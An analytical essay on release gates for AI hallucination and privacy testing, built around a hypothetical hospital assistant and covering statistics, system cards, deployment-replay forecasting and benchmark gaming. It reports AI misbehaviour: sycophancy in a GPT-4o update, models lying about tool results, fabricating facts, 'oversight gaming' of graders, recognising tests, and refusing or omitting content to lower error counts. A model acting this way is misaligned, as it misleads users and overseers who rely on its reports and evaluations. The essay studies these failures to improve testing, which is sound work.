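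The right balance between repeating questions and adding new ones depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four, so it failed on nearly the same questions every time. Testers would learn little more about it by repeating the test, but they would learn more from new questions. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, the two figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so a single run could easily miss a failure.

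These scores are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which a text-only assistant doesn't have to do. On the text-only families, the nine best models were right all 16 times in 83% to 97% of cases. The "easy" questions weren't always easy for people either, who got 9% of the original ones wrong. People answered each question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

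The same average failure rate can affect the hospital's patients very differently. Suppose staff request 16 summaries during each patient's stay and 2% of all summaries are bad. If the failures are random, about 28% of patients get at least one bad summary. If the assistant always fails on the same records, 2% of patients get only bad summaries. Running each test record four times would help distinguish these cases, and the hospital could then add a limit on the share of records with any failure.

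### Rare but severe errors

If one summary in 10,000 contained a fatal dosing error, the invented hospital would see about one such error a week, but a test of 500 summaries would miss it 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 test cases without a fatal dosing error. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at about three billion runs without a failure.

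The hospital can use fewer test cases if it knows which summaries are dangerous to get wrong. Methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, can kill a patient who takes the weekly dose every day. Suppose one summary in 100 concerns a patient on this drug. If the assistant gets the dose right in 299 test cases about such patients, its error rate among them is below 1%, so these errors affect fewer than one in 10,000 summaries overall. Testing only summaries about these patients takes a hundredth as many cases to support the same claim.

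Kaur makes a similar point about expert attackers. In an illustrative calculation, an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. But both methods find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for. For the rest, the hospital has to rely on other safeguards, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose.

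### Many wards and many metrics

An overall pass can hide a very bad result for one group. If 25 of the 500 test cases come from the children's ward and 5 of them fail, that ward's failure rate is 20%, but the build still passes if there are no more than 5 failures elsewhere. Setting a separate limit for each ward would take more than 25 cases per ward, because even if all 25 passed, the ward's true failure rate could be as high as 11%. *RubricWorld* (2026), which proposes a way to revise automated graders, sensibly marks a claim as "unsupported" if the sample is so small that even a perfect result couldn't establish it.

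Testing every ward separately also makes it more likely that a good build will be blocked. Suppose the hospital has 20 wards and a good build has a 95% chance of passing each ward's test. If the results are independent and the build must pass all 20 tests before any ward can use it, it has only a 36% chance of release. Adding more required metrics also lowers that chance.

If each ward instead gets the assistant as soon as the assistant passes that ward's test, the danger is a false pass. Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly at the unacceptable level on all 20 wards, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it. There is then a 64% chance that at least one ward wrongly gets the assistant. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each ward would need 597 clean cases instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

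The same problem affects comparisons between models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After a correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. A hospital that bought a model because it ranked one place higher might have been relying on a chance difference.

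### Showing that a new version is no worse

Comparing two builds usually takes more cases than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts per model, whereas 299 cases without a failure can show that one model is below 1%. A small test will therefore often find no significant difference between two builds even when the new one is worse, so such a result does not show that they are equivalent (*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, 2026).

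A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new build is not meaningfully worse than the old one. The tester first fixes a margin, which is the largest deterioration that would not matter in practice. Both builds then answer the same questions, and the tester calculates a 95% upper limit on how much worse the new one could be. The new build passes only if this limit is below the margin.

Suppose the hospital sets a margin of 1 percentage point and gives both builds the same 500 records.

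| | New build's summary sound | New build's summary bad |
|---|---|---|
| Old build's summary sound | 489 | 5 |
| Old build's summary bad | 2 | 4 |

The old build has 6 bad summaries and the new one has 9, so both meet the fixed limit of 10. The difference is 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, which is far from significant on a standard test (p = 0.45). But the upper limit on the difference is about 1.5 points with Miller's formula for paired results, or 1.7 with a method better suited to small counts. Both are above the margin, so the hospital hasn't shown that the new build is no worse.

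Using the same records for both builds helps because a record that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. With the same totals from two separate sets of records, the upper limit would have been 1.9 points. Miller's formula for the number of questions shows where the saving comes from:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The z values set the risks of the two kinds of mistake, and δ is the difference that matters, here the margin. ω² measures how much the gap between the builds varies from question to question. The other two terms measure the randomness in each build's answers, divided by the number of runs. With one run each, the middle bracket is roughly the share of records on which the builds disagree, here 7 in 500, or 1.4%. For a 5% risk of accepting a build that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, (z₁ + z₂)²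 is about 6.2. The hospital therefore needs about 870 records, compared with about 1,470 per build if it tested each build on a separate set.

The margin has an even larger effect, because halving it quadruples the number of records. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action has serious consequences. For the hospital, 2 points would be far too large, since it would let a failure rate of 1.2% rise to almost 3.2%. A margin of half a point would be easier to defend to patients, but it would require about 3,500 records for each new build.

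## Whether gates stop releases and predict behaviour in use

Even a well-designed gate works only if people hold back a build that fails, and a build that passes behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Nobody can calculate in advance whether either will happen, and much of the public evidence on both comes from developers writing about their own systems.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

Maiorano published a run-by-run log of a release gate for a marketing assistant that had not yet reached customers. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and passes each question through specialised agents that look up information and write the reply. Each change to the main code triggered an automatic test. The log covers 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. A typical run took just under seven minutes.

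| Measure | How the program scores it | Pass mark | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of questions answered without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Context | Share of research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier messages | At least 90% | 100% |
| Speed | Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety | Share of safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
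| Evidence | Share of answers needing a source that cite one | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five pass marks. It marks a build for rollback if any score falls below 70% of its pass mark, which for evidence means below 56%. A build between those two levels goes on hold while engineers examine it. (Teams should not copy the paper's outline of the code literally. It treats a higher number as better on every measure, so it would reject a build for answering quickly.)

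The gate promoted 36 builds and marked two for rollback. Those two were tested in the first two runs, in which only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. By the third run the figure was 100%, and no later build failed on any measure.

Bad scores stopped a build twice. Both decisions were easy because the scores were far below the limit and no customers were waiting. The log has no example of the harder case, a build that narrowly fails just before a launch, because the gate never put a build on hold. Maiorano had also set the pass marks well below the assistant's usual scores. Task success was normally 92% to 95% before the study began, so a pass mark of 80% could catch a sharp drop but not a gradual decline.

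Two of the five measures showed no difference between builds. The context score was 100% every time. The safety score varied between 96% and 100%, but only when the set of questions changed. In all nine runs with 86 questions, for example, it was 97%. The same few questions may have failed each time, or the check may have been insensitive to changes in the assistant.

Maiorano calculates that without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both of the failed builds. This must be true, since they failed only on that measure. The result weakly supports the paper's claim that evidence coverage is the best detector of severe regressions, because the paper uses the gate's own scores to identify severe regressions. No customer used either build, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done.

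### What the marketing gate could not see

The evidence measure is the closest of the five to a hallucination test, but it only checks whether an answer cites a source. It would miss a real citation attached to the wrong claim, an error that remained common in HalluHard even with web search. Maiorano accepts that a system could game the check and suggests that legal products add a separate measure of whether the source supports the claim. The evidence measure scored 86% in two of the later runs, which is what one missing citation in seven would give, so it may also depend on very few questions.

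The gate has no separate privacy score. Its safety score covers both attempts to extract personal information and attempts to make the assistant ignore its instructions. With a pass mark of 95%, a build could leak personal data in a few tests and still be promoted.

A separate check of 60 answers suggests that the gate missed many problems. Maiorano took 20 answers that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, and showed them without the verdicts to two people and a more capable Gemini model. The model agreed with the gate on 63% of the answers, but its kappa was only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa with the gate was 0.17 for one person and 0 for the other.

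Maiorano argues that the disagreement is a strength because the gate and the judge detect different problems. This is a fair explanation for the 20 answers that the gate failed, 13 of which the judge accepted. Sixteen were too slow, and the other four had technical faults such as going to the wrong agent. A judge who reads only the text can't see either kind of problem.

The judge rejected 9 of 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults that included invented product features, answers that broke off and replies in the wrong language. The published agreement figures imply that the two people rejected 6 and 4 of the same 40, so even the most lenient of the three rejected one in ten. That may be tolerable for a marketing assistant with an 80% pass mark, but the hypothetical hospital, with a limit of 2%, could not use a grader that missed so many faults.

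The paper reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. Those runs were more tests by the same gate in the same staging environment, so they can't confirm that the gate's decisions were right.

### A launch that testers had doubts about

OpenAI's review of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, says the company released the update despite a warning. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

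Before the launch, the automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their impressions. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results and launched the new version.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

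This documented withdrawal was for sycophancy, not hallucination or privacy. The update might well have passed a hallucination gate, since a model can flatter people without getting facts wrong. The case is still relevant to hallucination because OpenAI mostly tracked its hallucination scores at the time rather than using them as gates. The company would have weighed a poor score against evidence that users liked the model, much as it did with the testers' doubts.

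OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as a blocking concern, give more weight to hands-on testing, explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and consider an extra opt-in trial phase. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether the promise on hallucination has ever stopped a release. Companies have little reason to announce that they held back a model, and system cards normally describe models they have decided to release. The public record therefore contains many more passes than failures, however often companies hold models back.

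### What recent system cards report

The hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, is one of the card's shortest. It reports the drop in factual errors already mentioned and adds that the improvement is largest when the model has little time to reason. It states no pass mark, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what result would have delayed the launch.

OpenAI is much more explicit about dangerous capabilities. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. The card says that the framework required safeguards even for use by OpenAI's staff, and that OpenAI paused noncompliant internal work until it met the requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the launch, said that only a group of testers would initially get access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI is willing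 to restrict a model that reaches a predefined level, but the card's hallucination section doesn't define one.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, reports on hallucination in more detail. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, the knowledge benchmark described earlier, with no web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right minus wrong answers) was 0.57, which was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's.

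Whether this counts as a pass depends on the gate. If a model turns ten abstentions into five right answers and five wrong ones, its net score doesn't change. It would pass a gate that required the net score to stay about the same, but fail one that required no increase in wrong answers. Anthropic states no pass mark in this part of the card, and it released the model. That may be reasonable for a general assistant whose users can check its answers, but for a hospital, five extra wrong answers could easily matter more than five extra right ones.

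Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, had a similar split between its scores. It ranked first on AA-Omniscience's combined index but 15th on the benchmark's non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's release. A developer that chose the measure for its gate after seeing such results could make the same model pass or fail.

The Fable 5.1 card also reports a clear decline on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than several recent Claude models because it more readily wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt pushed it to. Its reasoning described the claims as false but low-harm. Anthropic published the decline and released the model anyway, so in practice it tracked the MASK score without using it to block the release.

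Another difficulty is that Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1, while most people use Fable. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the next versions, explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model and that Fable has extra safeguards. In version 5.1, those safeguards could pass conversations that touched on cybersecurity or biology to an older model. Anthropic tested some behaviour with the safeguards on and found that switching to another model made several results slightly worse, but it gave no hallucination scores for that setup. A hospital that asked Fable about infections might sometimes get its answer from a model with a different hallucination rate.

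### Forecasting from old conversations

A release gate assumes that test results say something about later use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of making that link at OpenAI. Their method replays old conversations with the new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify the user.
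2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to grade the replies for each type of misbehaviour, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each category's rate would be the same as the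 previous model's.

Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the five cases that only replaying predicted correctly were about extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change in either direction.

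The 92% also applies only to large changes, and a developer can't know before release which will be large. Across all 27 comparisons with the challenging prompts, the replay method got 20 right and the prompts got 16, which is a much smaller advantage.

The 54% figure is a reason for caution about tests made from difficult cases, including the user-flagged conversations in the Astra card. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they may not reliably predict whether a fault will become more common. This evidence covers only disallowed content, so hard tests of factual accuracy could predict better or worse.

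### How accurate the forecasts were

A gate with a fixed pass mark depends on predicting the rate itself, and the replay method did less well at this. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. They distinguished common misbehaviours from rare ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 they were not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The replay method was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

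Much of the reason is that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so "no change" was a hard forecast to beat. The replay method beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. That pattern is useful for a release gate, whose main purpose is to catch a build much worse than the last one, but the method can also raise false alarms.

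Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, without looking at the real results. Only the original forecasts were available when OpenAI had to decide on the launch, and they didn't significantly beat either simpler method. The final result against the challenging prompts was better (p = 0.047), but by then the researchers had corrected errors after seeing the outcomes, and they say it shouldn't count as confirmation.

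The table gives the forecasts for the three categories closest to hallucination and the study's largest error. All figures are per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4.

| Category | What the grader looks for | Forecast | Real rate | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Something presented as true that the model's own reasoning says is untrue | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | 339 | 247 | 244 |
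| Lying about tools | A misreported or invented result from a tool | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Replaying old conversations predicted the real rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate tripled. For the other three categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecast. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

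Under a hypothetical limit of 200 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed comfortably on the forecast of 127, but its real rate was 60% over the limit.

Most of the largest errors seem to have an engineering cause. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations that users had originally had with GPT-5.2, and others they had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The two sets of rates were fairly close, differing by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The gap between replayed and real GPT-5.4 replies was bigger, which suggests differences between the test software and the live product. They suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating replies, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but they would need to forecast another release to show that the fix worked.

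### No direct test of hallucination or privacy forecasts

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual error or the disclosure of personal information. "Fabricated facts" counts a false statement only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue, so it would exclude a wrong dose that the model believes is right. "Lying about tools" is closer to the invented hospital's concerns, since it might cover a summary that misreports a blood test fetched from the record.

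The study therefore can't show whether a good hallucination or privacy score predicts good behaviour after release. Replaying real requests worked for several related kinds of misbehaviour, which is some reason to think it would predict hallucination better than a set of hard questions would. The inference is weaker for privacy, because a contextual leak depends on who is asking and what that person is allowed to see. A grader would need the access rules as well as the conversation.

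Williams and colleagues' sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that outside developers build on OpenAI's models. A hospital's note-summarising assistant would usually belong to at least one of those groups.

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts only for models that OpenAI released, and any study of this kind has the same limit. If a gate blocks a build, nobody learns how it would have behaved in use, so false blocks are much harder to detect than false passes. A developer could learn a little by giving a blocked build to a few informed volunteers, but this would be hard to justify for a system that might leak patients' records.

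### Why replaying requests may still be worthwhile

Models are less likely to recognise a test when it replays real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and identify which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, and wrongly classified about 5% of real conversations as tests. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones than the conventional tests did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, replay results should be more trustworthy than results from conventional tests.

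The method is harder to use with an assistant that takes actions, because the outside world has changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model shouldn't send real emails or alter real records during a test. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers used a second model to imitate the replies that tools would have given. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to some services. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this help. OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra before its launch, and found about 53% fewer serious signs of misaligned behaviour than with GPT-5.6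 Sol.

Organisations without their own logs can replay public conversations instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of cases, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

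The invented hospital could use a smaller sample than OpenAI, which needed hundreds of thousands of conversations because most of the misbehaviours were so rare. At the forecast rate for fabricated facts, 500 replies would contain fewer than one fabrication on average. If 2% of the hospital's summaries are bad, replaying 500 requests should produce about ten bad summaries, and clinicians could grade the full set just as they grade the existing test.

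The hospital would have no old requests before its first release, so it would have to start with the invented cases and perhaps a trial on one ward. For later builds, it could replay a random sample of recent requests against copies of the records as they were when staff made the requests. If it used current records instead, a new blood result could make a correct summary look wrong. The real records would have to stay within the hospital's systems, with access limited to staff entitled to read them.

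The hospital would still need its 300 unauthorised requests, including the billing clerk's, to test privacy alongside replay. Most ward staff ask about their own patients, so a random sample of 500 requests might contain no attempt to see a record without permission. The hospital should also grade a sample of real summaries after each release, using the same rules as in the test. If the error rate is 2% in the test but 5% on the wards, the pass mark is too lenient or the test cases are too easy, and the hospital can correct them before the next build.

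## How a gate can be passed without a safer model

A build can reach a pass mark because its developer made it safer, but it can also get there in other ways. The general argument has four premises:

1. The score stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. The invented hospital wants summaries that don't mislead doctors, but it counts summaries in which a grader finds an unsupported statement.
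2. The release depends on the score.
3. People who want the release therefore put their effort into the score.
4. Some changes raise the score without serving the goal, and they often cost less than changes that do both.

If all four premises are true, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than the same score would have been before anyone was aiming for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger version of this claim, Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That seems too strong for release gates. If the hospital's engineers fix a search step that sometimes fetches the wrong patient's notes, the score and the product both improve. How much the evidence weakens depends on the fourth premise, which is true of some tests much more than others.

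The usual defences weaken different premises. Counting refusals and omissions alongside errors weakens premise 1 because the score then covers more of the goal. Hidden questions weaken premise 3 because nobody can target questions they haven't seen. Outside testers also weaken it because they gain less from a launch. Fixing the settings and the number of runs in advance weakens premise 4 by ruling out some of the easy ways to raise a score. Premise 2 has to stay, because without it the score would be tracked but couldn't stop a release.

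### Cheating and honest selection

Some developers cheat. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted its Llama 4 model's benchmark scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

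An honest team can also get a misleading pass by keeping whatever scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate tends to overstate its true gain, because luck helps determine which candidate scores best. Suppose a change makes a build one point worse, and random error in the test has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, by about half a point on average. A team that tries many changes and keeps the ones that score well will end up keeping some harmful ones.

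This happens by chance, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards, where the top score is likely to be an overestimate even on a private test. Rules against cheating don't prevent it either, so a gate also needs rules on how many tries a team gets.

### Training towards the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that one training dataset for Olmo 3, an open model, contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error.

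Developers routinely filter out exact copies like these, but their filters miss most reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder one. They then tried the filtering methods that several developers have published, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded copies.

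To measure the effect, they fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. They estimated that such copies occur naturally at about this rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no copies in the data. In a separate experiment with far more copies, the score rose by about 20 points on MuSR but stayed flat on a related test of detective stories. That test was a poor comparison because the model started out close to guessing on it.

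Hidden questions alone are not always enough to expose this problem. Here, the gains extended to questions the models had never seen, so holding back half of the test would not have revealed it. A different test of the same ability is more likely to do so.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects new clinical cases from online medical communities every week, and 84% of the 38 models it tested did worse on cases that postdated their training data. On another regularly updated benchmark, *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points less on newer ones. Contamination is one explanation, but a model may also fail on a newer case because medical knowledge has changed, and *LiveClin* attributes the drop to both.

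Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried to separate memory from competence. They showed 14 models only the answer choices from public medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorised questions therefore seem to explain little of their scores, though this method probably can't detect the effect of training on reworded copies. Removing the answer choices had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

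The invented hospital wrote its own patient records, so its supplier can't have trained on them before the first test. But if the contract lets the supplier train on customers' requests, running the gate sends the supplier all 500 questions, and the next model may have learned from them. The hospital's contract should forbid that training.

### Refusing and leaving things out

The easiest way for a model to make fewer false statements is to say less. Among the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested on short questions, the one with the lowest hallucination rate refused 57% of the questions, though it should have been able to answer all of them. The hospital's requirement of 475 usable summaries rules out refusal on that scale, but a build can still leave difficult material out of its summaries.

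Suppose each claim in a summary has an independent 0.15% chance of being unsupported. With 20 claims per summary, about 3% of summaries contain an error and the build will probably fail. Cutting each summary to 10 claims lowers the figure to about 1.5%, so the build will probably pass, but the assistant is no more accurate and doctors get half as much information. If the missing half includes drug allergies, patients are less safe.

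Cutting a summary to its safest ten claims lowers the hallucination count but raises the omission count, so the separate omission metric recommended earlier would catch this if it had its own limit. The team also needs to define "usable" before the test starts, or it may decide afterwards that a patient's name, age and ward were enough.

### Longer answers

If a test rewards good content, a developer can raise a model's score by making its answers longer. In HealthBench, each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An extra paragraph may meet another positive criterion, and it lowers the score only if it meets a negative one.

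OpenAI acknowledges that developers can use long answers to raise scores artificially, and it adjusts for length. For HealthBench Professional, on a scale of 0 to 100, the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 0.00294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. Every additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points, or 0.00294 points per character, and shorter answers get a bonus. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over 2,000. The penalty is 0.00294 × 1,185, or about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7.

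Adjusting scores for answer length can change which model comes out ahead. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that, with extended reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment but lost 57.8 to 59.1 after it. The size of the penalties implies that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and Sol's about 3,100. A gate requiring a raw score of 65 would have passed only Claude, while one requiring an adjusted score of 58 would have passed only Sol.

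The length penalty reduces the incentive to pad answers but doesn't remove it. HealthBench Professional has so few criteria per question that meeting one more can add tens of points. If adding 500 characters has a 5% chance of gaining 50 points, the average gain is 2.5 points, while the penalty is 1.47.

Developers can also tune their products to a published scoring formula. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical system made up of several agents, compared the scores of 525 answers with their lengths. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, and above 5,000 the length penalty outweighed what the extra text earned. *MDIA* then told its system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789, which reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, so this could be a real improvement, but a higher score on the same benchmark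 used to choose the range can't show that they do.

A length bonus could also raise the score of a short, harmful answer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prevents this by giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, whatever its length. The hospital's separate limit for major hallucinations serves the same purpose.

### Wording that sways a model judge

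A language model used as a grader can reward features of an answer that have nothing to do with whether it is right, such as length. Other such features are probably easy to find, since the metrics that Norman and colleagues tested mostly rewarded wording and style. A team that adjusted its assistant to score well with such a grader would soon have it citing sources in a confident, formal style, whether or not the claims were correct. This can happen unintentionally if the team tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that scores highest.

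A model may also game a test unprompted. OpenAI checks Astra's written reasoning for "oversight gaming", in which the model thinks about how a grader will mark its work and acts on this in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show. The check covers only the reasoning the model writes down.

One remedy is to hide the summary's style by having a program split it into bare claims, such as "potassium 4.1 on Tuesday", and giving the judge only those claims and the record. Another is to use one judge during development and a different one for the gate. OpenAI follows this principle when it tests attempts to get round Astra's safety training, taking half the attacks from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data. Two judges may share weaknesses, though, so clinicians should also re-mark a random sample of the summaries that passed.

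### Trying several times

As calculated earlier, a build with a true failure rate of 3% has a 28% chance of passing a gate that allows four failures in 200 cases. If it fails and the team tests it again on 200 fresh cases, it gets another 28% chance. By the same formula as for repeated sampling, the chance that it passes at least once in five tries is

1 − (1 − 0.28)⁵ = 1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81

So a build that should usually fail will pass about 81% of the time without any change. The hospital's own gate, with 500 cases and ten failures allowed, is stricter, but the same build would still have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

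In practice, tries are often less independent than this. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and rerunning one build on the same cases changes only the random part of its answers. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how much a leaderboard lead should count if the developer had secretly tested many versions and submitted the best. In the scenarios they considered, 27 related versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity between versions therefore reduces the problem, but much of it remains.

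The number 27 comes from Meta, which Singh and colleagues found had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. To see how much such testing could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but the identical copies clearly show that a developer allowed to withdraw the lower score can gain several places without improving its model.

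Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A release gate can use similar rules. The hospital should log every run, including those that crashed, and allow a retest only after the team has changed something and recorded the change. It is legitimate for a team to fix a fault and retest, but the retest needs fresh cases.

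The gate could also become stricter as the number of tries grows. Allowing one failure in 200 instead of four would cut the bad build's chance of passing within five tries from 81% to about 8%, but a good build with a true rate of 1% would then fail any single test 60% of the time. A confirmation test would reject fewer good builds. If a build that passes must pass once more on 200 new cases, with no retries, the bad build's overall chance of passing falls to about 23%, while the good build still has a 95% chance of passing the confirmation test.

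### Astra's changing hallucination rate

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that included a hallucination rate. Forlini tracked that rate through archived copies of the page.

| Copy of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm Eastern time | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

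With a pass mark of 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again in little more than a day.

OpenAI told Fortune that some variation between runs and settings is normal, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model, its settings and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

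Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of test items, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can rerun an evaluation quickly and that a better score helps its marketing. The number of items matters because two runs of an unchanged model would differ by 2.2 points or more roughly one time in five with about 200 items, but almost never with 5,000.

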